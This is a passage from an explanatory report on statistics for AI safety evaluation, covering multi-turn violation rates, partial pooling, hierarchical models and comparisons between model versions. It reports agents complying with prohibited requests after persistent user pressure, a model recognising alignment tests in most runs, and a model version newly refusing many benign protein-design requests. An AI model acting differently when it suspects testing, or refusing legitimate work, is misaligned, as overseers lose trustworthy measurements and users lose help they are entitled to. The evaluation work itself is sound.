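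GPT-4o's rate of breaking the rules was 5% with one turn, 11% with four, 17% with eight and 22% over the full conversation. The rate rose from 18% to 58% for Mistral Large 3 and from 0% to 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the safest model. One-turn results would have ranked the 13 models correctly, apart from a few ties, so a short test could be good enough for choosing between them. But GPT-4o's one-turn result would underestimate how often it breaks the rules in long conversations by a factor of more than four.

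Some agents refused a prohibited request but carried it out later, when the simulated user kept pressing. This was rare in the strongest models and much more common in weaker ones. In 16 unsafe conversations that Asif and colleagues plotted, no failure happened in the first four turns, half had happened by turn 11, and the last happened at turn 19. Those 16 can't be typical of the whole benchmark, because 11 of the 13 models had some failures that took only a single turn. But they show that a correct refusal at turn 3 is weak evidence that the agent will still refuse at turn 15.

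Longer conversations give a model more chances to fail, so part of the increase could come from repetition alone. To check, Asif and colleagues compared the adaptive user with one that did not see the agent's replies. GPT-4o's rate rose from 11% to 22% when the user adapted, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 1% to 4%. The number of turns and the user's behaviour are therefore both part of the context, and an evaluator who records only the topic of each conversation leaves out two of the main reasons why results differ.

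Evaluators also have to decide which prompts belong to the same context. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) used numerical representations of the text to group prompts with similar meanings, and let the data influence the number of groups. They then estimated one success rate per group and gave each group equal weight. On four sets of security attacks, they found that treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

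The grouping can change which model looks safer. On one set of attacks, the ordinary average success rate was 31% against the model Mamba and 21% against the model Pythia. With the learned groups, the rates were 26% and 24%. With hand-labelled groups, they were 20% and 23%, which reverses the order. Neither grouping is clearly right, though the learned one predicted held-out results somewhat better on that set. Both models are small and old by current standards. Still, anyone who reports a single success rate for an attack is choosing how to weight its variants, even if unintentionally.

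### Partial pooling, step by step

Partial pooling, a compromise between pooling and separate estimation, is an old idea in statistics. It reached language model testing partly because a model's score can change with the wording of the prompt. In 2024, Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues introduced PromptEval, a method that combines information across prompt templates and test questions. They used it to estimate how a model's score varied over 100 templates, with about as many runs as two templates would normally need.

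For violation rates, the calculation has three steps. The evaluator finds the overall mean, estimates τ, and then combines the mean with each context's own rate:

estimate = w × (context's own rate) + (1 − w) × (overall mean)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. Complete pooling sets it to 0 and separate estimation sets it to 1. Under the beta-binomial model, which assumes that the contexts' true rates follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1), the weight is

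w = n / (n + m), where m = p̄(1 − p̄) / τ² − 1

The number m measures the evidence from the other contexts in equivalent runs. With an overall mean of 1% and τ of 0.5 percentage points, m = 0.0099 / 0.000025 − 1 = 395, so the evaluator in effect adds 395 imaginary runs, containing about 4 violations, to every context.

Now suppose one context has 12 violations in 200 runs, an observed rate of 6%. Its weight is 200 / 595, or 0.34, so the estimate is

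0.34 × 6% + 0.66 × 1% ≈ 2.7%

If the evaluator investigates any context whose estimated rate exceeds 5%, this one passes. Under the pooled model, the probability that its true rate is above 5% is only about 0.2%. When the rate is estimated separately from the same 200 runs, starting from the assumption that every rate is equally likely, that probability is about 79%.

Nearly everything depends on τ, as the next table shows for the same 12 violations.

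| Spread between contexts (τ) | Weight on the context's own rate | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.02 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 points | 0.34 | 2.7% |
| 1 point | 0.67 | 4.4% |
| 2 points | 0.89 | 5.5% |

With τ at 0.5 points, a context would need 26 violations in 200 runs, an observed rate of 13%, before its estimate crossed the 5% line. More data would help, because w rises with n. At a steady observed rate of 6%, the estimate would cross the line after about 1,580 runs, or roughly eight rounds. During those rounds, users would be getting a much worse system than estimated.

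The arithmetic is correct if this context comes from the same population as the others. When 95% of the rates in that population lie between 0.3% and 2.2%, a count of 12 is more likely to come from a context with a somewhat high rate and an unlucky sample than from one with a rate of 6%. Drift breaks the assumption of a shared population. If an update has damaged the model's behaviour in one context, that context's rate no longer comes from the population that the earlier data described, and the other 19 contexts provide little information about it.

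The evaluator could estimate τ, the spread across contexts, from the current round rather than from past rounds. The bad context would then increase the estimated spread, which would reduce the shrinkage of its own estimate. In a typical round with one context at 6% and the rest at 1%, the estimate for the bad context would be around 4.3%. This is better than the 2.7% obtained with the historical τ, but still below the threshold.

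### Lower total error, worse for the outlier

Partial pooling has a strong mathematical case behind it. In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein proved that anyone estimating three or more averages at once can do better than report the raw averages, even if the quantities have nothing to do with one another. Willard James and Stein published an explicit formula in 1961. A common version, for four or more averages, pulls each observed value yᵢ towards the overall mean ȳ:

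estimate = ȳ + [1 − (k − 3)σ² / Σ(yⱼ − ȳ)²] × (yᵢ − ȳ)

Here k is the number of averages and σ² is the chance variance of each. The term in square brackets serves as w. If the observed values are widely scattered, the sum is large and the bracketed term is close to 1, so there is little shrinkage. James and Stein showed that these estimates have a lower expected total squared error than the raw averages, whatever the true values are.

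The best-known demonstration of shrinkage uses baseball. In 1975 Bradley Efron and Carl Morris used 18 players' batting averages from their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of the season. Shrinking the early averages towards their mean cut the total squared error by a factor of about 3.5. It didn't help with Roberto Clemente, who had started at .400 and really was better than the others. Shrinkage lowered his prediction to about .290, but he hit .346 for the rest of the season, so the shrunken estimate missed by about as much as the raw one.

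The guarantee covers the total, and a safety evaluator often cares more about the worst context. Return to the weight of 0.34. For an ordinary context, partial pooling reduces the expected squared error from 0.49 to 0.17, in squared percentage points. For a context with a true rate of 6%, it raises the error from 2.8 to 11.3. With 19 ordinary contexts and one bad one, even the total gets worse, rising from 12.2 to 14.5. This doesn't contradict James and Stein, whose formula recalculates the weight from the current data. An evaluator who fixes the weight from past rounds loses that protection. (Their theorem also assumes normally distributed data with equal variances, and counts of rare violations have neither property.)

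Efron and Morris saw the problem in the early 1970s and proposed limited translation, which shrinks estimates as usual but never moves an estimate more than a set distance from its raw value. Suppose the limit is one standard error. If an evaluator calculates the standard error from the overall rate of 1%, she gets 0.7 points, so the estimate for the bad context can't fall below 5.3%, and it triggers the alarm. If she calculates it from the context's own rate of 6%, she gets 1.7 points, so the estimate can fall to 4.3%, and the context passes again. The remedy works, but she needs to settle details like this before looking at the results.

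Another remedy is to change the assumption about the population. A heavy-tailed distribution allows for extreme contexts, which a bell-shaped or beta distribution treats as nearly impossible. A mixture allows for them explicitly. Suppose the evaluator thinks that one context in 20 may have gone wrong, and that the violation rate in such a context could be anything from 0% to 20%. If a context has 12 violations in 200 runs, the probability that it has gone wrong is about 90%, and its estimated rate is 6.0%. A context with 3 violations still gets an estimate of about 1.2%, almost the same as before, so the mixture keeps most of the benefit of pooling for ordinary contexts. However, the evaluator has to guess how often contexts go wrong, and with a guess of one in 100, the bad context's estimate falls to 5.0%, right at the threshold.

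The simplest check is to calculate how surprising the raw count is, without using the shrunken estimate. If true rates vary around 1% with τ of 0.5 points, a context produces 12 or more violations in 200 runs about once in 4,000 times. With 20 contexts, that would happen in one round in 200. The same calculation can be used to set the alarm threshold. The earlier threshold of 8 was set as if all contexts had the same true rate, and with this much ordinary variation it would give a false alarm in about 16% of rounds. A threshold of 10 reduces that to 3% and detects a context with a true rate of 6% about 77% of the time.

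The alarm for changes in behaviour should be calculated separately from the partially pooled estimate. Partial pooling is a good way to estimate behaviour in ordinary contexts from limited data, but it pulls unusual results toward the average, so using it as the alarm hides the kind of change that the evaluator most needs to find.

### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

Evaluators have started to use these methods, mostly to measure what models can do. Capability tests of agents can cost hundreds of dollars per task, so data are scarce and borrowing information from related tasks is attractive. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presented software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The software fits hierarchical statistical models, which group repeated answers by question, questions by subject area, and so on, with partial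 pooling at each level.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling the answers gives an overall score of about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical model gave an overall score of about 65%, midway between the two areas. A plain average of the two scores would have given the same result, so most of the improvement came from weighting the areas equally. Luettgau and colleagues concede that averaging by area could fix the score, but argue that the margin of error would still be unreliable.

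Their evidence on agents is more directly relevant to safety checks. They analysed 11,650 attempts at 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general AI assistants. On most tasks the models either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, fitted these results much better than a binomial model. Violations may well follow the same pattern, with a few prompts that nearly always produce one and many that never do.

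Two of their choices would need to change in a search for drift. In the coding and reasoning example, they started by assuming that subject areas differ very little, with a spread of around 0.1 in the logarithm of the odds. At a 1% violation rate, that corresponds to τ of about 0.1 points, the row of the table where an observed 6% became 1.1%. Thousands of answers outweighed this assumption in their example, but a dozen violations might not. They also treat two models as performing equally when the narrower of the two uncertainty ranges lies entirely inside the wider one. A context with very few runs has a wide range that can easily contain a narrow one, so an evaluator who used this rule to compare two months could mistake a lack of data for stability.

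The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has recommended similar statistical models. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that the set could have included. They tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks. Two AI models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which is usually the one that matters for a safety check.

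NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the same work, gives an example of two tasks with equal average scores but different patterns of variation. Models scored about 83% on each of the two reasoning tasks. On word problems about small tables, they tended to get a given question either consistently right or consistently wrong. On questions about logical fallacies, answers to the same question varied more from run to run, and average scores differed less between questions. Adding questions is more useful in the first case, and repeating them is more useful in the second. In a safety check, the first pattern would mean that certain prompts reliably produce dangerous behaviour, which an attacker could exploit.

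Evaluations of agents have further levels, because a task can have several scenarios and each scenario several configurations. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends resampling at every level to calculate margins of error, because resampling only individual runs makes the margins far too narrow. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, Microsoft, 2026) likewise separates the noise between repeated runs from real differences between tasks.

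How much the choice of method matters depends on the amount of data. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, compared four approaches, from simple margins of error to hierarchical models. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from cluster resampling, which repeatedly redraws whole groups of results. Steadiness is useful in a capability estimate, but as the worked case showed, an estimate can also be steady because it fails to reflect a bad context.

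Evaluators can also use partial pooling to decide when to stop collecting data. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes another AISI tool, which keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. In nine trial settings with about 2,000 planned runs each, it would have cut 57% to 97% of the runs and changed no score by more than about 2 percentage points. However, in simulations with moderate differences between items, ranges that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

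Pilditch's tool has a safeguard for rare events that a safety evaluator could accidentally disable. When the measured score is below 1%, the tool requires a much narrower range before it stops, but it doesn't do this for scores near 100%. If fewer than 1% of answers are violations, an evaluator who records violations as successes gets the safeguard. Recording the safe answers as successes instead would turn it off, because the same data would then give a score above 99%.

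These studies do not show how well partial pooling detects drift. Luettgau and colleagues mention that it could be used to compare runs from different times, but their examples compare subject areas, models and reasoning settings. The NIST study compares models and questions, and the ICML paper varies the method and the amount of data. Pilditch warns that drift during an evaluation could invalidate the decision to stop, but the nine trial settings vary the type of score and the level of performance.

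Adding time to a hierarchical model is not difficult. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains that defence testers use such models to allow for day-to-day deviations in a system's performance. The basic version treats each day as a random departure from a constant average and ignores the order of the days, whereas drift begins on some date and lasts. The model could therefore treat the start of a real change as ordinary daily variation.

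Separate estimation avoids the shrinkage and can still produce a single summary. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, estimate each prompt's rate from its own runs. They can then report the worst prompt's rate, or the number of prompts whose rate exceeds some limit, instead of the average. They also choose which prompt to run next by how much it should reduce the uncertainty in the chosen summary. On two agent benchmarks, this needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than spreading them evenly. On a set of 100 harmful requests, it offered little advantage because GPT-4o mini behaved the same way on nearly all of them. A count of contexts with rates above 5% is closer to what a safety evaluator wants than a mean, but it will be noisy with 200 runs per context. The highest observed rate will also usually overestimate the highest true rate.

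### Tests as a context of their own

All these methods estimate how much contexts differ by comparing the contexts in the test. If they all share a feature that real use lacks, such as being recognisable as a test, the comparison can't measure that feature's effect. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

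A careful model might consider whether it is being tested and then act as it would have anyway. But the finding means that almost all the test results come from one side of a possible divide in behaviour. Between-context variance could be close to zero across 20 test contexts while all 20 differ from ordinary use by the same amount. Pooling would then give a precise estimate of behaviour under test, separate estimation would give 20 less precise ones, and partial pooling would shrink those 20 strongly towards a mean that may not apply to users.

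An evaluator might try to avoid this by looking only at the remaining 4%, which is 8 runs in a context with 200. If none of the 8 contains a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate, with 95% confidence, is still 31%. That limit assumes that a model which doesn't mention being tested hasn't noticed, and that the 8 runs are otherwise like the rest. They may differ because their prompts were the least suspicious.

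## Comparing a new model version with the old one

If two versions of a model recognise a test equally often, a comparison between them can be sound even when neither score reflects behaviour in ordinary use. Evaluators still have to separate real changes from chance variation and compare results prompt by prompt, because an update can make a model better on some prompts and worse on others.

### How to compare two versions

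The evaluator sends the same prompts to both versions and holds everything else fixed, including the system prompt, the tools, the reasoning effort and how she accesses the model. She runs each prompt many times on each version, alternating between versions so that a busy server or a filter update halfway through affects both.

Suppose one prompt leads to 5 violations in 50 runs of the old version and 20 in 50 runs of the new one. Fisher's exact test measures how easily luck could produce that split. If the version made no difference, the 25 violations would fall at random among the 100 runs, and the chance that exactly k of them landed in the old version's 50 would be

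P(k) = C(50, k) × C(50, 25 − k) / C(100, 25)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 5 and 20, in either direction, is about 1 in 1,000.

An evaluator who tests hundreds of prompts separately has to correct for multiple comparisons, for instance with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. She should also set a minimum effect size before seeing the results, because with enough runs even a trivial change becomes statistically significant.

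The last step is to try the whole procedure on data in which the version can't matter. For each prompt, she pools the 100 results, splits them at random into an "old" group and a "new" group of 50 each, and repeats every test with the same thresholds. Any prompt the procedure flags is a false alarm. After a thousand shuffles, she knows how many prompts it would flag by chance. But shuffling can't reveal a fault that affects all the runs of one version. If she tested the old version in July and the new one in August, and a shared filter changed in between, the shuffled data would look fine and the filter's effect would look like an effect of the new version.

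Using the same prompts also makes the average more precise. The evaluator calculates the difference dᵢ between the two versions on each of N prompts, and gets the standard error from the spread of those differences:

SE = (standard deviation of dᵢ) / √N

Suppose scores across 300 prompts have a standard deviation of 40 points, because some prompts are much harder than others, but the differences between the two versions on each prompt have a standard deviation of only 15 points. The standard error of the average difference is 0.9 points if the results are paired by prompt, and 3.3 points if they are treated as coming from two unrelated sets of prompts.

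### Gains and losses in the same update

Xu and Wu followed most of this procedure with three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Between July 30 and August 13, 2026, they asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each, for a total of 135,000 answers. The questions came from three benchmarks: 500 from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), 100 from Omni-MATH hard (olympiad mathematics) and 300 from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its answer. They classed a question as reliably changed if the difference was at least 20 percentage points and passed Fisher's test after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

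| Update | Benchmark | Change in average score (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
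| | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

All nine comparisons contain both reliable gains and reliable losses. From OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average IFBench score rose by 1.9 points, but performance got reliably worse on 25 of the 300 prompts. Scores for whole subjects could also move in the opposite direction from the average. In the same update, the overall SuperGPQA score rose by 2.3 points, while the score on its 57 medical questions fell by 3.2 points.

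Noise is unlikely to explain this. Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, and in every comparison at least 95% of the shuffles produced no flagged questions. Some of the 457 changes they found may still be false, because the Benjamini–Hochberg correction allows up to 5% of flagged questions to be false alarms on average, or about 23 here. The total also includes some questions more than once, since the comparison between GPT-5.4 and Sol spans the two smaller updates.

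Software engineers use the term "negative flip" for a question that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. Many evaluations look for negative flips with one run per version, but Xu and Wu's data show that this works badly. They drew one of the 50 runs at random for each model and question. Of the 202 reliable losses, 87 appeared as negative flips, 105 showed no change and 10 looked like improvements. Only half of the 175 negative flips in the single runs were reliable losses. Xu and Wu cite similar results from Cacioli's 2026 study of smaller open models, in which single runs missed 42% of reliably changed questions and wrongly flagged 25% of unchanged ones.

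The study has a few weaknesses. Xu and Wu tested the three models one after another instead of alternating between them, so any change at OpenAI during those two weeks could look like a difference between versions. They set reasoning effort to "medium" throughout, but on the mathematics questions GPT-5.4 used about 8,100 tokens per request and GPT-5.5 about 4,150. The comparison is fair for a customer who changes only the model's name, but it is poorly suited to explaining why the score changed. They also chose benchmarks on which the models often gave inconsistent answers, and rejected several popular ones, such as GPQA Diamond, where the models were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The share of changed questions would probably be lower on the rejected benchmarks.

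More importantly, these are all capability questions. The results show that an average can hide losses after an update, but they are not evidence that harmful behaviour follows the same pattern.

The procedure also needs changes before it can detect rare violations. Suppose each version is run 50 times on each of 300 safety prompts, and one prompt never produced a violation before the update. If nothing else has changed, the new version would have to produce 13 violations in 50 runs (26%) on that prompt before the corrected test detected the change. For many kinds of harm, a much smaller increase would be unacceptable. An evaluator can regain statistical power by combining the prompts within a context. With ten prompts in a context, she has 500 runs of each version, and a rise from 5 violations to 25 has a p-value of about 0.0003, well below the 0.0025 that the Bonferroni correction requires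 with 20 contexts. However, gains and losses within the same context can then cancel again.

### Changed habits and lost abilities

IFBench has two official scorers. The strict one takes an answer as it stands, while the loose one first strips away some surface formatting. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04, so nearly all of the loss was in exact formatting. A person reading the answers might not notice, but the loss would still hurt a company that processes them automatically, because an answer its software can't read is as useless as a wrong one.

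*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. Its most famous result was that GPT-4 seemed to have lost almost all its ability to recognise prime numbers. The first version of the paper tested this using only primes, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the test confused behaviour with ability. A model that has started to answer "composite" every time will fail on every prime, and a test without composite numbers can't show whether the model has lost the ability or only changed its default answer.

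Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to the 500 primes. On this larger set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version answered "composite" 98.7% of the time, so it got nearly every composite number right but only 2.4% of the primes. It had also stopped showing its work, although the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4. Without that request, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the March version's advantage came from writing out the steps. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the original prompt rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

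The critics were right that this was weak evidence of lost ability, since the June version might have done well if a different prompt had got it to reason. But the service had changed, as Chen and colleagues said, and anyone whose software relied on the old prompt got worse answers. All four models are long obsolete, but safety evaluators face the same ambiguity when harmful answers disappear after an update. Repeating the old prompts can't show whether the new version has lost the ability to give those answers or has stopped giving them to people who ask in a particular way.

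### Eight models and two groups of raters

Direct comparisons of safety across versions are rarer and less clear-cut. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) tested four models that accept both images and text, then tested a successor to each with the same 726 prompts. Professional testers had written the prompts to elicit help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half the prompts used an image, and each of those had a text-only counterpart. People rated every response on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful", giving 82,256 ratings in total.

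The main text and the appendix give different figures for the older models. In the main text, the attack success rate on text-only prompts is 0.043 for GPT-4o and 0.262 for GPT-5, which would be a sixfold increase. Yet the same paper reports a 4% decrease. The appendix gives GPT-4o's text-only rate as 0.30, which explains the contradiction. It also gives an overall rate of 0.19, which matches the 19% in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), an earlier paper on the first phase. The appendix figures are therefore almost certainly right, and the apparent sixfold increase is an error.

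The next table uses the appendix, where an attack generally counts as successful if the rating is above "not at all harmful". The last column, calculated from the full distribution of ratings, counts only ratings of "moderately harmful" or worse.

| Old and new model | All prompts | With an image | Text only | Moderately harmful or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% | 15.2% → 12.7% |
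| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% | 5.7% → 8.2% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% | 53.4% → 43.4% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% | 30.9% → 26.9% |

GPT's overall rise of 8 points combines a large rise on prompts with images and a small fall on text. Qwen's overall fall combines a large fall on images and a small rise on text. An evaluator who tested only text would have concluded that GPT had become slightly safer and Qwen slightly less safe, the opposite of the overall result in both cases.

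The result for GPT also depends on what counts as harm. The share of responses rated "mildly harmful" rose from 4.0% to 13.9%, while the share rated worse than that fell. For Claude, both shares rose. Anyone worried mainly about serious harm would therefore conclude that the GPT update was an improvement and the Claude update a deterioration.

A change in how GPT declines requests may explain part of this. Raters marked 62.8% of GPT-4o's results as default refusals (stock replies such as "I can't help with that"), compared with 0.4% of GPT-5's. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that the company trained its earlier model o3 to refuse but trained GPT-5 Thinking for "safe completion", which focuses on giving a safe answer rather than on deciding whether to refuse. The paper doesn't cover GPT-4o, so it supports this explanation only loosely. Raters have nothing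 to object to in a stock refusal, but some might well find a cautious paragraph about a dangerous subject mildly harmful.

The raters are another possible cause. Seventeen people rated the first phase and twelve the second. The statistical analysis of refusals lists 29 participants, so the two groups apparently had nobody in common. Ford and colleagues allow for differences in strictness between individuals, but without shared raters their model can't distinguish between the second group being stricter on average and the new models being worse. Disagreements were most common between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", which is where GPT's increase occurred. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, raters scored 0.94 for GPT-4o's responses and 0.28 for GPT-5's. Much of that drop could come from the loss of easily rated refusals.

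If the second group of raters was stricter, that could explain a good part of the rise for GPT and Claude, since most of it was in mild ratings. It can't explain all the changes, because the same group rated Pixtral and Qwen, whose rates fell. Having the second group rate a sample of the old responses would have shown how much of the rise came from stricter rating.

The number of ratings also makes the study look more precise than it is. Each model answered each prompt once, so the 82,256 ratings cover 5,808 responses, an average of about 14 each. Many ratings of one response are good evidence about that response, but they don't show what the model would have answered on a second try. Run-to-run noise can't explain the large differences, such as the tripling of GPT's rate on image prompts, but it might explain small ones, such as the 2-point rise in Qwen's text-only rate.

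### Three versions of Claude Opus

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison. It tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests come in sets of three that ask for the same kind of work on different proteins: a benign human protein, a borderline one from a dangerous pathogen, and a "dual-use" one such as a toxin, research on which could also help make a weapon. The study ran each prompt five times on each model in May 2026, with the same system prompt. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 were all still available, so it could test the three versions at the same time and with the same graders.

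Based on the majority result of each prompt's five runs, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 agreed on all 141 prompts. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results like these, uses only the prompts on which two versions disagree. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, there would be a chance of about 1 in 4 million that all 23 would go the same way.

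Of the 23 new refusals, 21 were on benign prompts and 2 on borderline ones. The refusal rate on benign prompts rose from 33% to 77%, while all three versions refused every dual-use prompt. A check that used only dual-use prompts would have shown no change. To measure how well a model tells dangerous requests from legitimate ones, Weidener and colleagues subtract its benign refusal rate from its dual-use refusal rate. Opus's score fell from 0.67 to 0.23. Someone who treats refusals as a sign of safety would have seen the overall refusal rate rise from 75% to 91% and read it as progress.

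It isn't clear that the model itself became more cautious. Weidener and colleagues attribute Anthropic's refusals to the access path, meaning everything between the user's request and the response, including filters before and after the model. The study records "safety policy" as the reason for 2,218 of the 2,223 refusals from Anthropic's four models. Weidener and colleagues think this suggests a small set of standard refusals rather than a judgement about each request. However, the scoring rules assign that reason automatically when a content filter blocks a response, so the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A follow-up test provides more persuasive evidence, because the great majority of refusals from Anthropic models arrived with a marker for filtered content and no text for a grader to judge.

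The comparison shows that the served system changed between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but not whether the change came from the weights, a filter or both.

In a follow-up test, Weidener and colleagues examined whether the system prompt had caused the differences between providers. They ran 36 of the prompts on five models under four alternatives: no system prompt, one that asked the model to act as a responsible researcher, one that vouched for the user's credentials, and one that told the model to refuse when in doubt. Opus 4.7's refusal rate stayed between 94% and 100%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's between 81% and 87%. Amazon Nova Pro's was 0% under the first three alternatives and 87% under the last. Mistral Large 3's went from 0% to 36%, and DeepSeek R1's ranged from 4% to 31%.

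Weidener and colleagues interpret the small change in the Anthropic models' refusal rates as further evidence of a filter that works independently of the system prompt. But Opus 4.7 already refused 97% of these prompts, which left almost no room for an increase. Sonnet's average also hides a larger change. It refused every borderline and dual-use prompt under every system prompt, so only the benign third could vary. Its refusal rate on those benign prompts was 42% with the original system prompt and 62% with the one that vouched for the user, which would be expected to lower refusals. Both figures come from only 12 prompts, and their margins of error overlap. If the rise is real, something in the access path was affected by the system prompt.

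The graders had changed for this test as well. One of the replacements wrongly labelled many long technical answers as "non-responsive", a label that the main study counts as a refusal. DeepSeek R1's refusal rate without a system prompt was 93% with those answers included, and fell to 15% when Weidener and colleagues excluded them.

### Stable families and changing versions

Other evidence suggests that safety behaviour changes less than these results imply. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models on four safety benchmarks, measuring how often each model refused harmless requests and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. Both rates differed more between families, such as Llama and Qwen, than between generations of the same family. The paper suggests that each developer's approach to safety training matters more than the model's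 size or design.

This makes sense, and the sample of more than 7 million responses is impressive. But the statistical support for stability is weaker, because it rests on three generations in each of two model families. The differences between the families were not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07 for refusals and p = 0.14 for unsafe answers).

The detailed results also show sizeable changes within model families. On ToxiGen, a benchmark about hate speech, three successive Llama models refused 6.6%, 17.1% and 8.6% of the harmless prompts. The discussion of stability mentions only the first and last figures, so the refusal rate seems to have barely changed. OR-Bench tests whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, and it also includes some harmful requests. Qwen's rate of unsafe answers on this benchmark fell from 4.3% to 0.3% and then 0.2%.

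Llama's rate of unsafe answers on ToxiGen stayed close to zero, at 0.03%, 0.05% and 0.11%. The change is very small in percentage points, but the rate nearly quadrupled. The choice of grader made a bigger difference, as a second grader put the last figure at 1.12%, ten times as high. Across all the models and benchmarks, the two graders' results had a correlation of 0.99 for refusals but only 0.36 for unsafe answers. The evidence that refusal behaviour is stable is therefore better than the evidence that harmful behaviour is stable.

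Most of the apparent conflict with the other studies arises because they compare different things. Al Hasan and Biswas ask whether a model resembles its relatives more than it resembles other developers' models, while Ford and colleagues ask whether it behaves as its predecessor did. A model can resemble its relatives and still behave differently from its predecessor, as Ford and colleagues' own results show. In both phases, the order from safest to least safe was Claude, GPT, Qwen and Pixtral, even though Claude's attack success rate had doubled by the second. Someone relying on developers' reputations would have predicted the ranking correctly but missed that increase.

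The studies also tested different systems. Al Hasan and Biswas ran the weights on their own machines at a temperature of zero, without a provider's filters or routing. RefusalBench measured commercial services with both in place. If the weights in one family behaved consistently for years while the filters around a commercial model changed with every release, RefusalBench would record a change that the audit of open models would not. Neither study tested the same weights both ways, so it remains unknown how much of the difference comes from filters.

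An evaluator deciding whether to approve a new version can reasonably use the model family's record as a first guess about its behaviour, but the record can't replace comparing the new version with the old one. Opus 4.6 matched Opus 4.5 on all 141 prompts, but 23 changed with Opus 4.7, and the evaluator couldn't have predicted those changes from the earlier match.

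## Deciding whether earlier results still count after an update

An evaluator who has just started testing a new version usually has much more data on the old one. Suppose she has 4,000 runs of the old version with 40 violations, a rate of 1%, and only 200 runs of the new one. She could use only the new runs. She could pool everything, as if the update had changed nothing. She could run a statistical test and pool only if it finds no difference between the versions. Or she could keep the old results but give each old run less weight than a new one.

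Discarding the old results avoids any assumption about the update, but it makes the estimate less precise. If the new version produces 2 violations in 200 runs, the estimated rate is again 1%, with a 95% range from 0.1% to 3.6%. Pooling the old and new results narrows that range to between 0.7% and 1.4%. The narrower range is right only if the two versions behave alike, and the evaluator doesn't yet know whether they do.

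### When a test finds no difference

Statisticians call the test-first approach test-then-pool. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls*, a simulation study, describes a typical version from medicine, in which researchers use Fisher's exact test to compare patients from earlier trials with patients in the current one. If the difference isn't significant, they merge the two groups and give every patient equal weight. An AI company does much the same if it runs a short check after an update, sees nothing alarming and keeps quoting its old figures.

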